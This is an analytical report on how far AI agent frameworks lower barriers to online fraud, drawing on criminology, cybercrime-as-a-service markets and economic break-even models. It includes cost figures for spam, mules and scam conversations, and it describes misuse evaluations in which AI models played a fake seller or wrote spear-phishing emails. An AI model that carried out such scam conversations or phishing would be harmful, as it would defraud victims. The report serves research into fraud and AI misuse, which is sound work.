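# How much do AI agent frameworks lower the barrier to online fraud?

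## What it takes to run an online fraud, and what AI agents could change

Online fraud is the use of the internet or the telephone to trick people out of their money. It includes fake investments, false invoices, shops that never ship anything, and people who pose as a bank, a lover or a grandchild. Criminologists usually class it as cyber-enabled crime, an old kind of offence that computers extend in scale or reach. They distinguish it from hacking, which could not exist without computers. *Reconsidering Crime and Technology* (Lusthaus, 2024) finds that this distinction is unclear in practice. INTERPOL estimates that financial fraud of all kinds cost $442 billion worldwide in 2025 (Gulf News, *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025*).

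An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that runs in a loop with memory and tools, so it can carry out tasks with many steps. An agent framework is ready-made software for building and running agents. Much of the work in a scam is messaging, record-keeping and small online tasks, which is roughly what people build agents to do. How much easier agents make fraud, and for whom, depends on what it takes to run a scam.

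### One scam, step by step

Criminologists use crime script analysis to break an offence into steps, from preparation to aftermath. *Understanding eWhoring* (Hutchings and Pastrana, 2019), a study of people who pose as someone else in paid sexual chat, traces the method to the cognitive science concept of "schemata", the mental outlines that help people behave appropriately in social situations.

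In romance-baiting, an offender builds an emotional bond with a victim and then steers them into a fake investment. The offender first has to find people to approach, then contact them, usually from a profile with someone else's photographs and a plausible life. Most of the work is exchanging greetings and sympathy for weeks before mentioning money. Eventually the victim pays into what looks like a trading platform. The offender then has to turn the payment into money they can spend, a step known as cash-out, before a bank notices and freezes it. The payment often passes through money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. The offender also has to avoid punishment to defraud more people.

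Other researchers divide the sequence differently. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) uses UK fraud law and past incidents to derive six stages at which a criminal might look for information: planning, reconnaissance, falsification (fake people, websites and documents), engagement, evasion and scaling. None of them covers moving the proceeds. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), an analysis of nine fraud communities on a dark-web forum from 2018 to January 2026, makes laundering a separate stage because the forum has a separate community for it. A test built around the information a criminal might seek could find a chatbot very helpful and still leave out laundering, the step where many frauds would fail.

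### The barriers

A barrier to entry is anything a person must have or learn before they can run a fraud. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, argue that technical skill matters little in today's cybercrime economy, contrary to the popular view, because offenders copy or buy existing scripts, templates and code, or rent the whole capability (cybercrime-as-a-service). In their account, the constraint on cybercrime businesses is the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and managing customers. Fraud also requires social skill, because someone has to keep up a believable conversation in the victim's language, and a template is of limited help when the victim asks an unexpected question.

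The conversation also takes a lot of labour. INTERPOL (2026) says that scam centres worldwide involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficking victims forced to defraud others. Criminal organisations would probably not house and guard so many workers if they had a cheaper way to hold these conversations.

Money can replace some skill and labour. The goods and services that Lusthaus lists on criminal marketplaces include email lists, personal data, coding, hacking and cash-out services. But buying requires contacts, and these are hard to trust. Lusthaus notes that a cybercriminal's business partners are anonymous criminals and that no court will enforce a deal with them. Marketplaces respond by vetting members, holding payments in escrow and publishing ratings. These measures favour people who already have a reputation over newcomers.

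Cashing out and avoiding prosecution are partly the same barrier, because the mules who move the money also help hide the scammer. *The Grandparent Scam* (2024), a case study of fraud against older people, compares mules to the layers of transactions that money launderers use, since each mule, often unaware of the scheme, puts distance between the scammer and the money. When the mules are in many countries, it is hard to find where the crime began or which country's courts should try it. INTERPOL says that police regularly shut down scam centres, but that the leaders remain hard to identify behind intermediaries and shell companies.

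Getting started is also only one of several hurdles. Hughes and colleagues borrow a model from Ross Anderson and colleagues (2021), who treat a criminal technique like a start-up. It needs the right preconditions, a way past the barriers to entry, and a path to scale. It then meets bottlenecks, needs defenders to be absent or ineffective, and finally reaches saturation, when more offenders or more messages bring in less per attempt. A tool could help many people past the barriers to entry, but most of them could still get stuck at the bottlenecks.

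### What an agent framework adds to a chatbot

A plain chatbot produces one reply per prompt. Hughes and colleagues describe two changes that turn a chatbot into an agent, using programming tools as their case. First, developers train the model to produce function calls as well as ordinary text. Function calls are lines in a fixed format that name an action, such as writing to a file, and its inputs. Second, developers add software that reads the model's output, carries out any actions it names and includes the relevant files with the next request. An agent is this model and software running in a loop.

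*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes further parts that make the loop useful over longer tasks. Memory modules store what happened earlier in the session and in past ones. The system plans, acts, checks the result and revises the plan. In larger set-ups, a coordinating agent hands subtasks to specialised agents that share a memory. A framework supplies these parts, so its user doesn't have to write them. Because an agent is software, one person can run many copies at once for the price of the computing.

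In the romance-baiting script, memory would let an agent mention the daughter's exam from week two in a message in week five. Tools would let it send messages without anyone pasting them. Parallel runs would allow a hundred such conversations at once, where one person could manage perhaps a handful.

Lazer and colleagues rank AI systems on five levels of autonomy, from 0 (one request, one answer) to 4 (continuous planning, acting and learning). A scammer who asks a chatbot to polish a love letter is using level 1. A program that takes each new contact through a fixed sequence, calling a model along the way, is at level 2. An AI that runs an entire campaign would need to be at least level 3, where the system plans and acts with little oversight. News reports tend to call all of these "AI fraud". Lazer and colleagues also warned in January 2026 that agents are unreliable in some areas, including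 social reasoning. Romance scams consist mostly of social reasoning, but models have improved since that warning.

The table shows the script alongside the barriers. The right-hand column is a judgement about what the technology could do, not a record of what offenders have done with it.

| Step | What the offender needs | What an agent could take over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding targets | Contact lists or a place to look; time to sift | Most of the searching and sorting |
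| Making contact | Believable identities; accounts that platforms do not close; the right language | Writing, translation and pictures, but not a lasting supply of accounts |
| Holding the conversation | Labour, patience, fluency | Potentially most of it |
| Getting paid | A persuasive request and somewhere for the money to go | The persuasion, but not the receiving account |
| Cashing out | Mules, accounts, partners worth trusting, some money up front | Record-keeping |
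| Staying unpunished | Distance from the money; a sense of what triggers an investigation | Little, and a commercial AI service can keep records that police may obtain |

Agents help most in the middle stages of a fraud, where the barrier is labour. In the final stages, the barriers are other people and institutions, such as banks, money mules, partners and police. How much agents help a given offender therefore depends largely on which barrier was stopping them.

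### Uplift, and for whom

Uplift is the extra fraud an offender can commit with AI, compared with what the same offender could commit using existing means such as free templates, kits, hired services and cheap labour. If a beginner sends out a fake bank message written by a model, and a copied template would have fooled just as many people, the uplift is zero.

Many published figures do not make this kind of comparison. A second INTERPOL (2026) release links AI to more than half of Africa's cybercrime. That figure measures how often AI is present, so it can't show how much of the crime would have happened anyway. INTERPOL's global assessment reports that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, but the offenders using each method may differ too. If the groups that already earned most were the first to adopt AI, a similar gap would appear even if AI had added nothing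 to their profits.

Uplift also depends on who the offender is. A novice has no experience, reputation or partners. A skilled individual can already run a fraud, or at least write the software for one, and works alone or with a few others. An organised group divides the work among specialists and has its own cash-out channels. The largest groups operate scam compounds, which are guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, run online scams. Lusthaus describes the groups at the upper end of this range as firms, some with physical offices.

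An agent cannot supply some of the things a novice lacks, so novices may not gain the most from agents even though they start with the least. An organised group already has those things and would use agents to cut its wage bill or to reach more victims with the same staff.

There are three ways in which AI could increase fraud, and arguments about the barrier often run them together. New people could become able to start. Existing offenders could do more. Each attempt could work better. A simple identity keeps them apart:

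total losses = number of offenders × attempts per offender × share of attempts that succeed × average loss

Fraud losses could climb steeply because organised groups have become more productive, even if the barrier to entry stays the same. The barrier could also fall a long way with little effect on losses. In an invented example, 1,000 offenders make 200 attempts each, 1% of attempts succeed, and victims lose $500 on average, for total losses of $1 million. If AI doubles the attempts per offender while warier victims bring the success rate down to 0.6%, losses rise 20% to $1.2 million with no change in the barrier. If AI instead brings in 500 novices who make 20 attempts each and succeed 0.2% of the time, the number of offenders rises 50%, but they add only 20 victims and $10,000 in losses, a rise of 1%.

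The number of people who start committing fraud does not depend only on ability. In *Use of Generative AI in Scams*, Schneier (2025) repeats the summary of a primer called *Scam GPT*, which points to economic and cultural shifts, such as precarious employment, that make people more likely both to commit scams and to fall for them. If the number of new offenders rose during the AI years, researchers would need to separate the effect of those shifts before attributing the rise to AI software.

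### A falling barrier or a gradual change?

INTERPOL's March 2026 assessment is the most prominent statement of the view that the barrier is falling fast. INTERPOL says that agentic AI systems can plan and execute complete fraud campaigns on their own, and its Secretary General, Valdecy Urquiza, speaks of "the industrialization of fraud". According to *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026), INTERPOL holds that generative AI and fraud-as-a-service platforms have lowered the barrier even for people with little skill. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* reports a third cause, cryptocurrencies. These make payment and cash-out easier, and agents help least with those steps, so some of the fall in the barrier may have little to do with AI. INTERPOL also expects the scale of offending to grow significantly over the next three to five years, and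 in June 2026 its cybercrime director described AI as "supercharging" online scams (CNA, *AI supercharging online scams across Asia, warns Interpol’s cybercrime chief*, 2026).

Security firms say similar things. F-Secure's *F-Alert Cyber Threats Bulletin September 2026* (2026) predicts that AI-enabled attacks will eventually target consumers and small businesses as the attacks become cheaper. F-Secure researcher Megan Squire says in Help Net Security's *The scam economy has found its AI upgrade* that scams are getting "so much more efficient", which is a claim about scammers' output, not about who can start scamming. Some academics share the concern. Lazer and colleagues argue that the features that make agents useful to defenders also speed up reconnaissance and social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up money or access.

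Hughes, Collier and Thomas, of the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, take the other side. From their study of underground forums, they see the existing service economy of cybercrime intensifying. A University of Edinburgh summary calls this "an evolution rather than a revolution", on the grounds that most cybercrime was already industrialised, deskilled and dependent on ready-made tools. In the researchers' data, AI coding assistants mainly help people who were already skilled. Collier's message to industry is "don't panic yet", though the three do report real adoption in social media bots and some forms of romance scam.

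Both camps expect established offenders to scale up. They disagree mainly about novices, and about how much weight to give to what agents can do when few offenders may yet be doing it. Views also differ within INTERPOL. The Thai news site RYT9's *อินเตอร์โพลเตือน AI ทำให้ภัยคุกคามไซเบอร์รุนแรงขึ้น* reported that its chief information security officer, Bjørn Watne, said in October 2026 that AI upgrades existing criminal techniques more than it revolutionises them.

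### Why the evidence does not settle it

Forum posts are useful evidence because offenders write them. But the forums that Hughes and colleagues read are open to anyone, and invite-only groups and larger criminal organisations communicate elsewhere. Someone who has found a profitable use for agents also has good reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues respond that a useful technique would normally lead to guides and services for sale, and they found very few. That seems a fair reply for hacking tools, though it is weaker for fraud, since they say their data offer little direct insight into corporate and consumer fraud, which seems to belong to more professional operations.

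Laboratory studies can show what a model is capable of, and a well-designed one can compare the same task with and without AI, which forum research cannot do. But researchers with time, money and expertise are poor stand-ins for a teenager with a laptop, and Hughes and colleagues think such studies are a poor guide to what criminals adopt. An experiment on the conversation step also does not test the other steps of the fraud.

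AI companies and security vendors see actual misuse, but only on their own systems. An offender who runs a downloadable model on a private computer, for example, will not appear in an AI company's logs. Both groups generally keep the underlying data to themselves, and security vendors have a commercial reason to present a few experiments as a major trend.

Official figures for online fraud are incomplete. Collier and Hutchings, in *Cybercrime*, point out that there is no central way to report cybercrime, so police forces, platforms and banks each hold only a fraction of the data. When the crime survey for England and Wales first asked about fraud and computer misuse, in 2016, the measured crime rate doubled, although offending had not suddenly increased. Surveys also miss victims who don't realise they were cheated. Even a complete count of victims would not show how much fraud involves AI,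 because victims can seldom tell whether a person or a program was typing.

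## How fraud methods spread and became services before AI agents

Online crime came to require much less technical skill as offenders began to sell ready-made kits and, later, to rent out whole services. Researchers have had years to study the results, so these changes are a useful guide to how AI agents might affect fraud, at least where agents resemble kits or rented services.

### From individuals to kits to services

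In the 1980s, people usually pictured a cybercriminal as a highly skilled individual who worked alone, finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, describes how this gave way to a picture of many unskilled people gathered around a few skilled ones. The skilled few packaged their methods into tools, and the rest, whom hackers mock as "script kiddies", bought or copied them. Over the past two decades, many sellers have moved from tools to subscription services.

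Phishing kits are an example of a packaged tool. Phishing means posing as a bank or another trusted organisation to get people to type their passwords into a fake website. A kit contains the fake site and the code that collects the passwords, ready to install, so the phisher doesn't have to build either. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) reports that sellers have also offered complete websites for Ponzi schemes, which are investment frauds that pay early investors with later investors' money.

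Zeus, a program that stole online banking details, is an example of a fraud tool that became a service. When it appeared in 2007, sellers charged several thousand dollars a copy. Buyers still had to get it onto victims' computers and write or buy a configuration file for each bank they wanted to target. After someone leaked the source code, anyone could get Zeus for free, but most people without technical skills still couldn't set it up. Sellers therefore began charging a monthly fee to configure and maintain it for them, which removed most of the skill barrier.

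A booter is a website where customers pay to flood someone's internet connection with traffic and knock them offline. The target is often an opponent in a video game. Collier and colleagues say customers need no technical skill. Operators often run a ticketing system or live chat for customers who can't get a payment through or don't understand what to do.

Kits removed most of the programming, and services removed most of the installation and upkeep. Hutchings says in *Cybercrime trajectories* that people usually need some technical understanding to use automated tools successfully. That is probably true of kits but not of services like booters.

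The buyer of a service still has a lot to do. Someone who rents ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays, gets the malicious software, a control panel and storage for stolen data, but must still get the software into a company's systems, set the ransom, collect it and launder it. Buyers also face the trust problem that Lusthaus describes, and Collier and colleagues say that the tools on sale are often expensive.

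Collier and Clayton describe the skill barrier as nonlinear, meaning one person who gets over it can usually lower it for everybody else by releasing a tool or running a service. So the barrier can stay high for years and then drop quickly once a single skilled person decides to share or sell.

Doyle and Moschetta (2026) say in *Tracking the unseen* that services opened cybercrime to organised criminals with relatively little technical expertise. Organised criminals usually already have partners and a way to launder money, so technical skill may have been the main thing they lacked. Services may therefore have helped them more than complete beginners.

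### The six stages, and phishing kits as a test case

*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) sets out the start-up model that Hughes and colleagues borrow. Its six stages are preconditions, barriers to entry, pathways to scale, bottlenecks, defenders and saturation. *Cybercrime gangs as tech startups*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the paper, adds that criminals, unlike other founders, have no access to finance. A gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for any new product out of its profits. The post compares this to running a tech start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

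Phishing kits fit the model well. The preconditions were that many people logged in to their banks with a password, and that email let strangers send messages under a false name for almost nothing.

The barriers to entry were building a convincing site and reaching enough people. Kits supplied the site, and newcomers could rent spam services to reach people. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) cites earlier research in which rented spam cost roughly $100–$500 per million emails and address lists cost $25–$50 per million addresses. At those prices, a newcomer could send a million messages for $125 to $550 without AI. Because every recipient got the same text, writing it added almost nothing to the cost per message.

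Phishing was also easy to scale up. A phisher could install the same kit on many sites, change the logo and buy more spam, and the kit's author could earn more by selling it to more phishers.

The bottleneck for phishers was moving the money. A stolen banking password is worth little until someone transfers the funds, which takes money mules or partners, and collecting more passwords doesn't bring in more mules or partners. Phishers also had to keep replacing sites that hosting companies took down.

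Spam filters, browser makers, hosting companies and bank fraud teams helped defend against fraud. Collier and Clayton quote a 2011 UK government statement that at least 80% of successful cyberattacks exploited weaknesses that simple good practice would avoid. In 2022, they saw little evidence of overall improvement since then.

Saturation sets in as fake messages become more common and people and filters get better at recognising them. Collier and Clayton say that phishing kits have barely changed in 15 years. This fits a crowded, mature trade, but it may also just mean that the old kits still work well enough. They think that cybercrime had largely stabilised by 2022, at about half of all crime committed for gain. Kits had made phishing very easy to start long before then, but it did not grow without limit.

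### What criminals could actually buy

*Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) provides the best measurement of how much a newcomer could buy. It starts from transaction cost economics, a theory of when a business makes something itself and when it buys it. Buying from a stranger works well if the product is standard, so that one seller's version is as good as another's. Online anonymous markets, where strangers make one-off purchases, should therefore attract whatever criminals can turn into a commodity. A component missing from those markets is probably hard to standardise.

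To work out what criminals might want to buy, the researchers took eight criminal business models from earlier research, including ransomware, the sale of stolen card details, and social engineering scams such as fake technical support. Every model needed ways to develop the attack, distribute it, take over the victim's computer or account, and cash out. The researchers divided these four steps into 13 components.

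They then looked for the components on eight markets between 2011 and 2017, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. Most listings on these markets were for drugs, so the researchers kept only those that an existing program had labelled "digital goods" or "miscellaneous", which left about 44,000 listings and 564,000 transactions. They labelled 1,500 of these listings by hand, added examples of the rarer categories, and trained a classifier to sort the rest by the words in their titles and descriptions. On average, about 78% of the classifier's labels were right (precision), and it found about 76% of the listings that belonged in a category (recall).

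Ten categories covered components that a criminal business might buy. The researchers counted the rest separately. These were mainly retail goods for the buyer's own use, such as a stolen Netflix account. They estimated sales by counting each buyer review as one sale at the listing's price at the time. This gives a minimum, because a buyer can leave one review for a large order or none at all.

| Category | Listings | Minimum revenue, 2011–2017 |
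| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,000 |
| Websites | 664 | $286,000 |
| Email (spam and address lists) | 550 | $97,000 |
| Phone | 261 | $75,000 |
| Malware | 310 | $58,000 |
| Botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 125 | $47,000 |
| Exploits | 115 | $18,000 |
| Remote access tools | 105 | $16,000 |
| Malicious apps | 144 | $13,000 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 |
| Customer service, code injected into bank websites, JavaScript malware | none found | none |
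| *Retail:* fake documents and money | 3,386 | $2,877,000 |
| *Retail:* guides and tutorials | 5,049 | $2,621,000 |
| *Retail:* vouchers, accounts and pirated goods | 6,472 | $1,482,000 |

The total is at least $15 million, with a little over $8 million for business components and nearly $7 million for retail goods. The researchers conclude that commoditization was "spottier" than people had assumed.

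Cash-out brought in 93% of the business revenue, but the category covers more than cashing out. Its biggest groups of listings were card numbers, full stolen card details, and guides to making money or recruiting mules. A card number is closer to a raw material for fraud than to a safe way of collecting the proceeds, so the 93% figure is weak evidence against the idea that cashing out is the hard part. Van Wegberg and colleagues note that the first use of stolen card details will probably alert the card company, which makes the details worthless to the next buyer.

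The other nine business categories together earned only about $610,000 in six years. Buyers spent more than four times as much on retail guides, whose main subjects were Bitcoin, making money and scamming. The researchers note that a guide differs from an outsourced service because the buyer still has to do the work.

For fraud, the most interesting gap is customer service, which in the researchers' model seems to mean dealing with victims, for instance talking them through a payment. Collier and Clayton describe ransomware groups that set up full customer service operations because victims struggled to pay in cryptocurrency. But van Wegberg and colleagues found no listings for customer service in their sample or in a keyword search of all the data. The phone category had a similar gap. Criminals wanted people who could trick victims over the phone, but sellers offered only the phone lines,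 so the work of persuading victims was not sold as a commodity on these markets.

Van Wegberg and colleagues infer that entry barriers remained because some critical steps were still hard to outsource. They cite an FBI figure of over $1 billion in ransomware profits in 2016, while all the business components on these markets brought in around $2 million that year. The main parts of a ransomware operation seemed to be on sale. If buying them were enough, the profits should have attracted many newcomers, and sales of the parts should have soared. Instead, monthly revenue excluding cash-out grew slowly, from about $5,000 in 2013 to $15,000 in 2017.

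The table's main weakness is that people may have been buying elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that subscriptions, affiliate schemes and services in other languages don't suit these markets. Booters and the Zeus set-up service both ran on subscriptions, and British police said that one young operator made $385,000 from a single booter. Reviews also undercount sales. The researchers put all trade on AlphaBay, drugs included, at $223 million, while US prosecutors put deposits there at $450 million, which the researchers think is somewhat too high. Undercounting matters less than subscriptions sold elsewhere, because doubling every figure in the table would still leave the component trade tiny next to ransomware.

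*Cybercrime as a Service* (Mauko, Johnson and Mariconti, 2026), the most recent overview, reviews 195 academic and non-academic publications and focuses on subscriptions. It defines the service model as a skilled person offering a complete attack to non-technical customers for a subscription fee. The review indicates that further commercialisation will lower the barrier to entry, make attacks more sophisticated and make services harder to shut down. It adds that organised crime groups and extremists may start to use such services.

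The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Van Wegberg and colleagues counted sales of separate parts, which the buyer has to assemble. Mauko and colleagues consider finished services, which need no assembly and did remove the skill barrier for the booter's customers. But Mauko and colleagues' conclusion about barriers is a forecast based on other people's publications, and van Wegberg and colleagues had already found some industry reporting "somewhat alarmist" compared with the sales they could measure.

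### Why services did not grow without limit

Rented services need people to run them, and the work is dull. Collier and colleagues conducted eleven interviews with people who operate booters and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on support and maintenance. They rented servers, moved to new ones when a hosting company threw them out, and dealt with customers.

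The work also brings little money or respect. Forum moderators may have to read hundreds of messages and abuse reports, often for nothing or for around $20 a month. Hackers admire technical mastery, but people tend to notice an administrator only when something breaks. One booter operator liked earning money while sitting in a chair smoking weed, but many others grew so bored that they quit. One person in a cybercrime chat channel said they once had a botnet but "got bored n deleted it".

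Managing the servers is boring, and the whole market is limited because few people are both able and willing to do it. When such a person leaves, a booter can quickly lose its reputation and its customers. A rush of new customers can also overwhelm the staff, and the service then fails and looks like a scam. The few services that cope tend to grow, and smaller ones resell their capacity. One operator told the researchers that 70% of the service's attack power came from other sites.

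Collier and colleagues say that most of these groups lacked the skill to automate the work. Hosting companies, payment firms and the police also kept shutting them down, which created more manual work. Collier and Clayton add that the few who could automate gained a huge advantage and often leased their systems to less skilled rivals.

The study covers booters, banking malware and forums, so it applies only indirectly to scams. Scam work is probably dull too, since much of it means sending similar messages all day. If software took over the dull part of running a service, its operators would benefit first, and novices would benefit later as customers of cheaper and more reliable services.

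### Why ordinary attacks get called sophisticated

In April 2020, a 17-year-old schoolboy in Lincolnshire copied the website of a gift voucher company and bought search adverts so that his copy appeared above the real one. He made £6,000 in a week before taking it down. The police later found 12,000 card numbers on his computer and 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000 in total. He had put £200,000 into cryptocurrency, which was worth more than £2 million by the time of his trial. The police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated, but Collier and Clayton, who describe the case, consider it "pretty run-of-the-mill".

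Collier and Clayton argue that nearly everyone involved in a cybercrime gains from exaggerating how sophisticated it was. The attacker wants to look competent, the victim wants to avoid blame for weak security, and the IT department wants a bigger budget. Police can cite the criminal's brilliance to explain a failure to catch them or to make an arrest look more impressive. Security companies have products to sell. Collier and Clayton don't think all these claims are cynical, because many people who make them don't know how common the techniques are.

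What counts as a sophisticated fraud also changes over time. Collier and Clayton cite legal research showing that the share of frauds that American courts treated as sophisticated rose from 2.9% in 2005 to 11.7% in 2013. Miriam Baer, the legal scholar whose explanation they follow, thinks that courts lowered their standard for sophistication while technology made once-difficult methods simple, and that the frauds themselves did not generally become more sophisticated.

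"AI-powered" could easily become the new "sophisticated", since the same people gain from saying it. ICAEW's headline *How AI is making Crime as a Service more dangerous than ever* (2026), from the body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, may well be accurate, but to judge it, readers need to know what the same services could do before. Collier and Clayton explain why such a claim might be inflated, but their argument can't show that any particular claim is false. They also accept that some attacks, such as state-backed ones, really are sophisticated.

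The schoolboy's case is also a baseline for measuring how much AI agents help fraudsters. In 2020, without an AI agent, he copied a shop, attracted its customers and received hundreds of thousands of pounds. Evidently, neither the technical work nor collecting the money was a great obstacle. He failed to keep the money because customers complained and the police investigated.

### How people learn fraud from others

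People can use a tool only if they know it exists and what to do with it. According to the criminologist Edwin Sutherland's theory of differential association, people learn crime through contact with others in close personal groups. They learn techniques, as well as the motives and excuses that make the crime seem acceptable.

Hutchings examined this and other theories using documents from 54 court cases, interviews with 15 police officers in specialist units in Australia, and interviews with active and former offenders. In her account, people who commit technical offences mostly learn from others. People who commit general offences, which take only ordinary computer skills, more often have goals they can't reach legitimately and then come across an opportunity, for example at work. One of her examples of a relatively simple, general offence is selling products that don't exist. If she is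 right, many fraudsters need little teaching, and a chatbot that taught them better would not change much. But her court and police evidence covers only people who came to the attention of the authorities, and they may differ from those who never did.

Earlier studies leave the role of teaching unclear. Hollinger (1993) found that students with more friends who broke into computer accounts were more likely to do so themselves, but did not establish whether the friendships or the break-ins came first. Walkley (2005) concluded that Sutherland's theory that people learn crime from others could not cover all fraud, because some fraudsters work alone.

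Forums let people learn fraud methods from strangers. Europol's *Crime Areas* describes one Russian-language forum for trading stolen card details that had more than 13,000 members and almost 4,000 visitors a day. Collier and Clayton say that what forum users call "advanced hacking" is often just sharing schemes, automation scripts and training materials. They also say that most people who start with petty fraud learn within a niche and drift between crimes of similar difficulty, rather than moving up to elite hacking.

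Research on West African fraud networks puts more weight on personal contacts. For *Understanding Cybercrime Perpetrators and the Strategies They Employ in Nigeria*, Aransiola and Asindemade (2011) interviewed offenders, most of them undergraduates in their twenties. Their strategies included local and international networking and collaboration with bank officials and security agents. A manual can explain why a friendly bank official is useful but can't introduce a newcomer to one, and much the same is true of an AI agent.

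### What this predicts for a new tool, and where the analogy may fail

If AI agents follow the pattern of kits and services, most novices will gain little from the technology itself. Many will be unable to set up even free software, as happened with Zeus, and the barrier will drop for them when somebody sells an agent as a service with support. The appearance of such services would therefore be a better sign of change than the release of a new framework. Experienced fraudsters should gain earlier, because they already have a working business that can use the tool. The types of fraud should stay much the same while the volume grows, until fraudsters run short of money mules, accounts or victims' trust.

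The analogy is weakest on labour. Kits and services mostly replaced technical skill, but an agent can also do some of the work of talking to the victim. Van Wegberg and colleagues found demand for this component but no sellers. The slow spread of other components is therefore weak evidence of how fast this one will spread. A long scam conversation was hard to standardise because it depends on what the victim says. An agent can generate a reply to whatever the victim says, so offenders may now be able to buy this component.

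Agents don't get bored. They may also remove one of the two obstacles to automation that Collier and colleagues describe, because someone who can't program can now ask a model to write the script. They help less with the other, because hosting companies and payment firms will keep closing accounts.

Kit buyers had to pay an anonymous criminal who might disappear with their money. An offender who uses a legitimate AI service pays a company that delivers what it sells, and can start on a small budget, which suits a small business. The same assistant can also explain what went wrong, which used to be the job of the booter's support chat. But an AI company can refuse requests and close accounts to protect victims, which kit sellers had no reason to do. Offenders can avoid that control by running a downloadable model on their own computers, but they then have to do more of the set-up themselves.

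Phishing kits stayed the same for 15 years partly because criminals had little capital to improve them. AI companies spend heavily on improving general-purpose models for legitimate customers, and criminals get the improvements without financing them. An agent that fails at some step of a fraud this year may succeed next year even if no criminal has worked on the problem.

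## When cheaper labour makes more fraud pay: the economic models

A scam is profitable only if the money a few people send covers the cost of talking to everyone who sends nothing. If AI agents take over those conversations at lower cost, scams that used to lose money may become profitable. Economic models can estimate how large that effect could be under given assumptions, but many of their inputs are guesses.

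### Profit and the break-even rate

Suppose an offender contacts N people at a cost of k each, and a share r of them reply. Each reply starts a conversation that costs c in wages or computing. A share p of the conversations end in a payment of L. The offender keeps a share s of that money after paying mules and losing some transfers to bank freezes. There are also fixed costs F, such as software, which stay the same however many people the offender contacts. Then:

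profit = N × r × (p × s × L − c) − N × k − F

Setting the profit to zero and solving for p gives the break-even rate, which is the share of conversations that must end in payment for the offender to cover costs:

break-even p = (c + k/r + F/(N × r)) / (s × L)

The first bracket is the full cost of one conversation, including the cost of the messages needed to get one reply and a share of the fixed costs. The second is what the offender keeps from one victim. In a large campaign where replies are cheap to get, the rate is close to c / (s × L).

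Getting a reply can cost more than a dollar, even with rented spam, which has cost $125 to $550 per million messages. At those prices, an offender who gets one reply per 10,000 messages pays $1.25 to $5.50 to start each conversation.

### A $70 delivery fee

In one common scam, the offender advertises free garden furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested whether AI models would play the seller, with a fee of $70. The example below uses that fee and Squire's average cost of about 1.5 cents per AI conversation. That cost covers an AI buyer as well as the AI seller, so it overstates what an offender would pay. The other values are illustrative.

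Suppose the offender keeps 60% of the fee, or $42, and each conversation costs $2 for a person's time and $1 for accounts and listings, which platforms keep closing.

| Costs counted | Person: cost per conversation | Person: break-even rate | AI: cost per conversation | AI: break-even rate | Fall in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | $2.00 | 4.8% | $0.015 | 0.04% | about 130-fold |
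| Conversation, accounts and listings | $3.00 | 7.1% | $1.015 | 2.4% | about threefold |

If the conversation were the only cost, the money from one victim would cover 21 conversations held by a person or 2,800 held by an AI, a difference of about 130-fold. With accounts and listings included, it covers 14 held by a person or 41 held by an AI, a difference of about threefold. That is still a big change for a small business, and a scam that 4% of people fall for would go from losing money to making it.

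The comparison assumes that the AI is as persuasive as the person, but a less persuasive AI can make as much money. With the $1 included, a person who persuades 10% of people makes $1.20 per conversation, and so does an AI that persuades 5.3%.

### The most that free labour can save

In general, if labour makes up a share q of an offender's costs, even free labour cuts total costs by a factor of at most 1/(1 − q), because the other costs remain. This is the same formula as Amdahl's law in computer science, which limits how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. In the delivery scam, labour is two-thirds of the cost, so the limit is a factor of three.

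Cheaper labour can cut costs further for scams that take more talking. If a romance-baiting conversation took 40 hours of work at $2.25 an hour and $10 of other costs, labour would be 90% of the total, and removing it entirely would cut the cost tenfold. Agents should therefore reduce the cost of long scams by a larger factor than that of short ones, as long as they can keep up a long conversation.

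The supply of mule accounts can also limit fraud. Suppose the delivery scammer's accounts can take only 100 payments a month before banks close them, and 10% of people pay. The offender then needs 1,000 conversations a month, with or without AI. These cost $3,000 with human labour, leaving a profit of $1,200, and $1,015 with AI, leaving $3,185. The offender earns more than two and a half times as much from the same number of victims. In the longer run, the extra profit could pay for more mules or attract competitors, and the number of victims would then rise.

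### A published estimate for phishing

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, estimated the profit from spear phishing, in which each message is tailored to its recipient. They multiplied the share of people who click a link, the share of clicks that lead to money and the average takings of $136. They then subtracted the cost of the phisher's time and a few cents per email for computing and new web domains, since spam filters block overused ones.

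The click rates came from the study's own experiment, in which AI and expert emails did about equally well, but the AI took one minute per email and the expert took 30. If 2.35% of clicks lead to money and the phisher could otherwise earn the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, the profit after subtracting that wage is $1.20 an hour for an expert writing by hand and $98 with AI. At the average US wage of $34.55, the expert loses $31 an hour, while the profit with AI is still $66. So AI may make phishing worthwhile even for people with decent alternatives.

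These profit estimates are probably too high. The researchers found no credible conversion rate for phishing, so they used 2.35%, the median for legitimate online marketing. They also left out any work after the click, which they acknowledge likely inflates the result. If each click needed ten minutes of a person's time, the AI's profit would fall from $98 to about $13 an hour.

Heiding and colleagues also count the cost of building the system, which they estimate at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. At the 2.35% conversion rate, a phisher would have to target 9,878 people to recover that cost. The number falls to 2,832 at a rate of 7.9% and rises to 45,860 at 0.6%.

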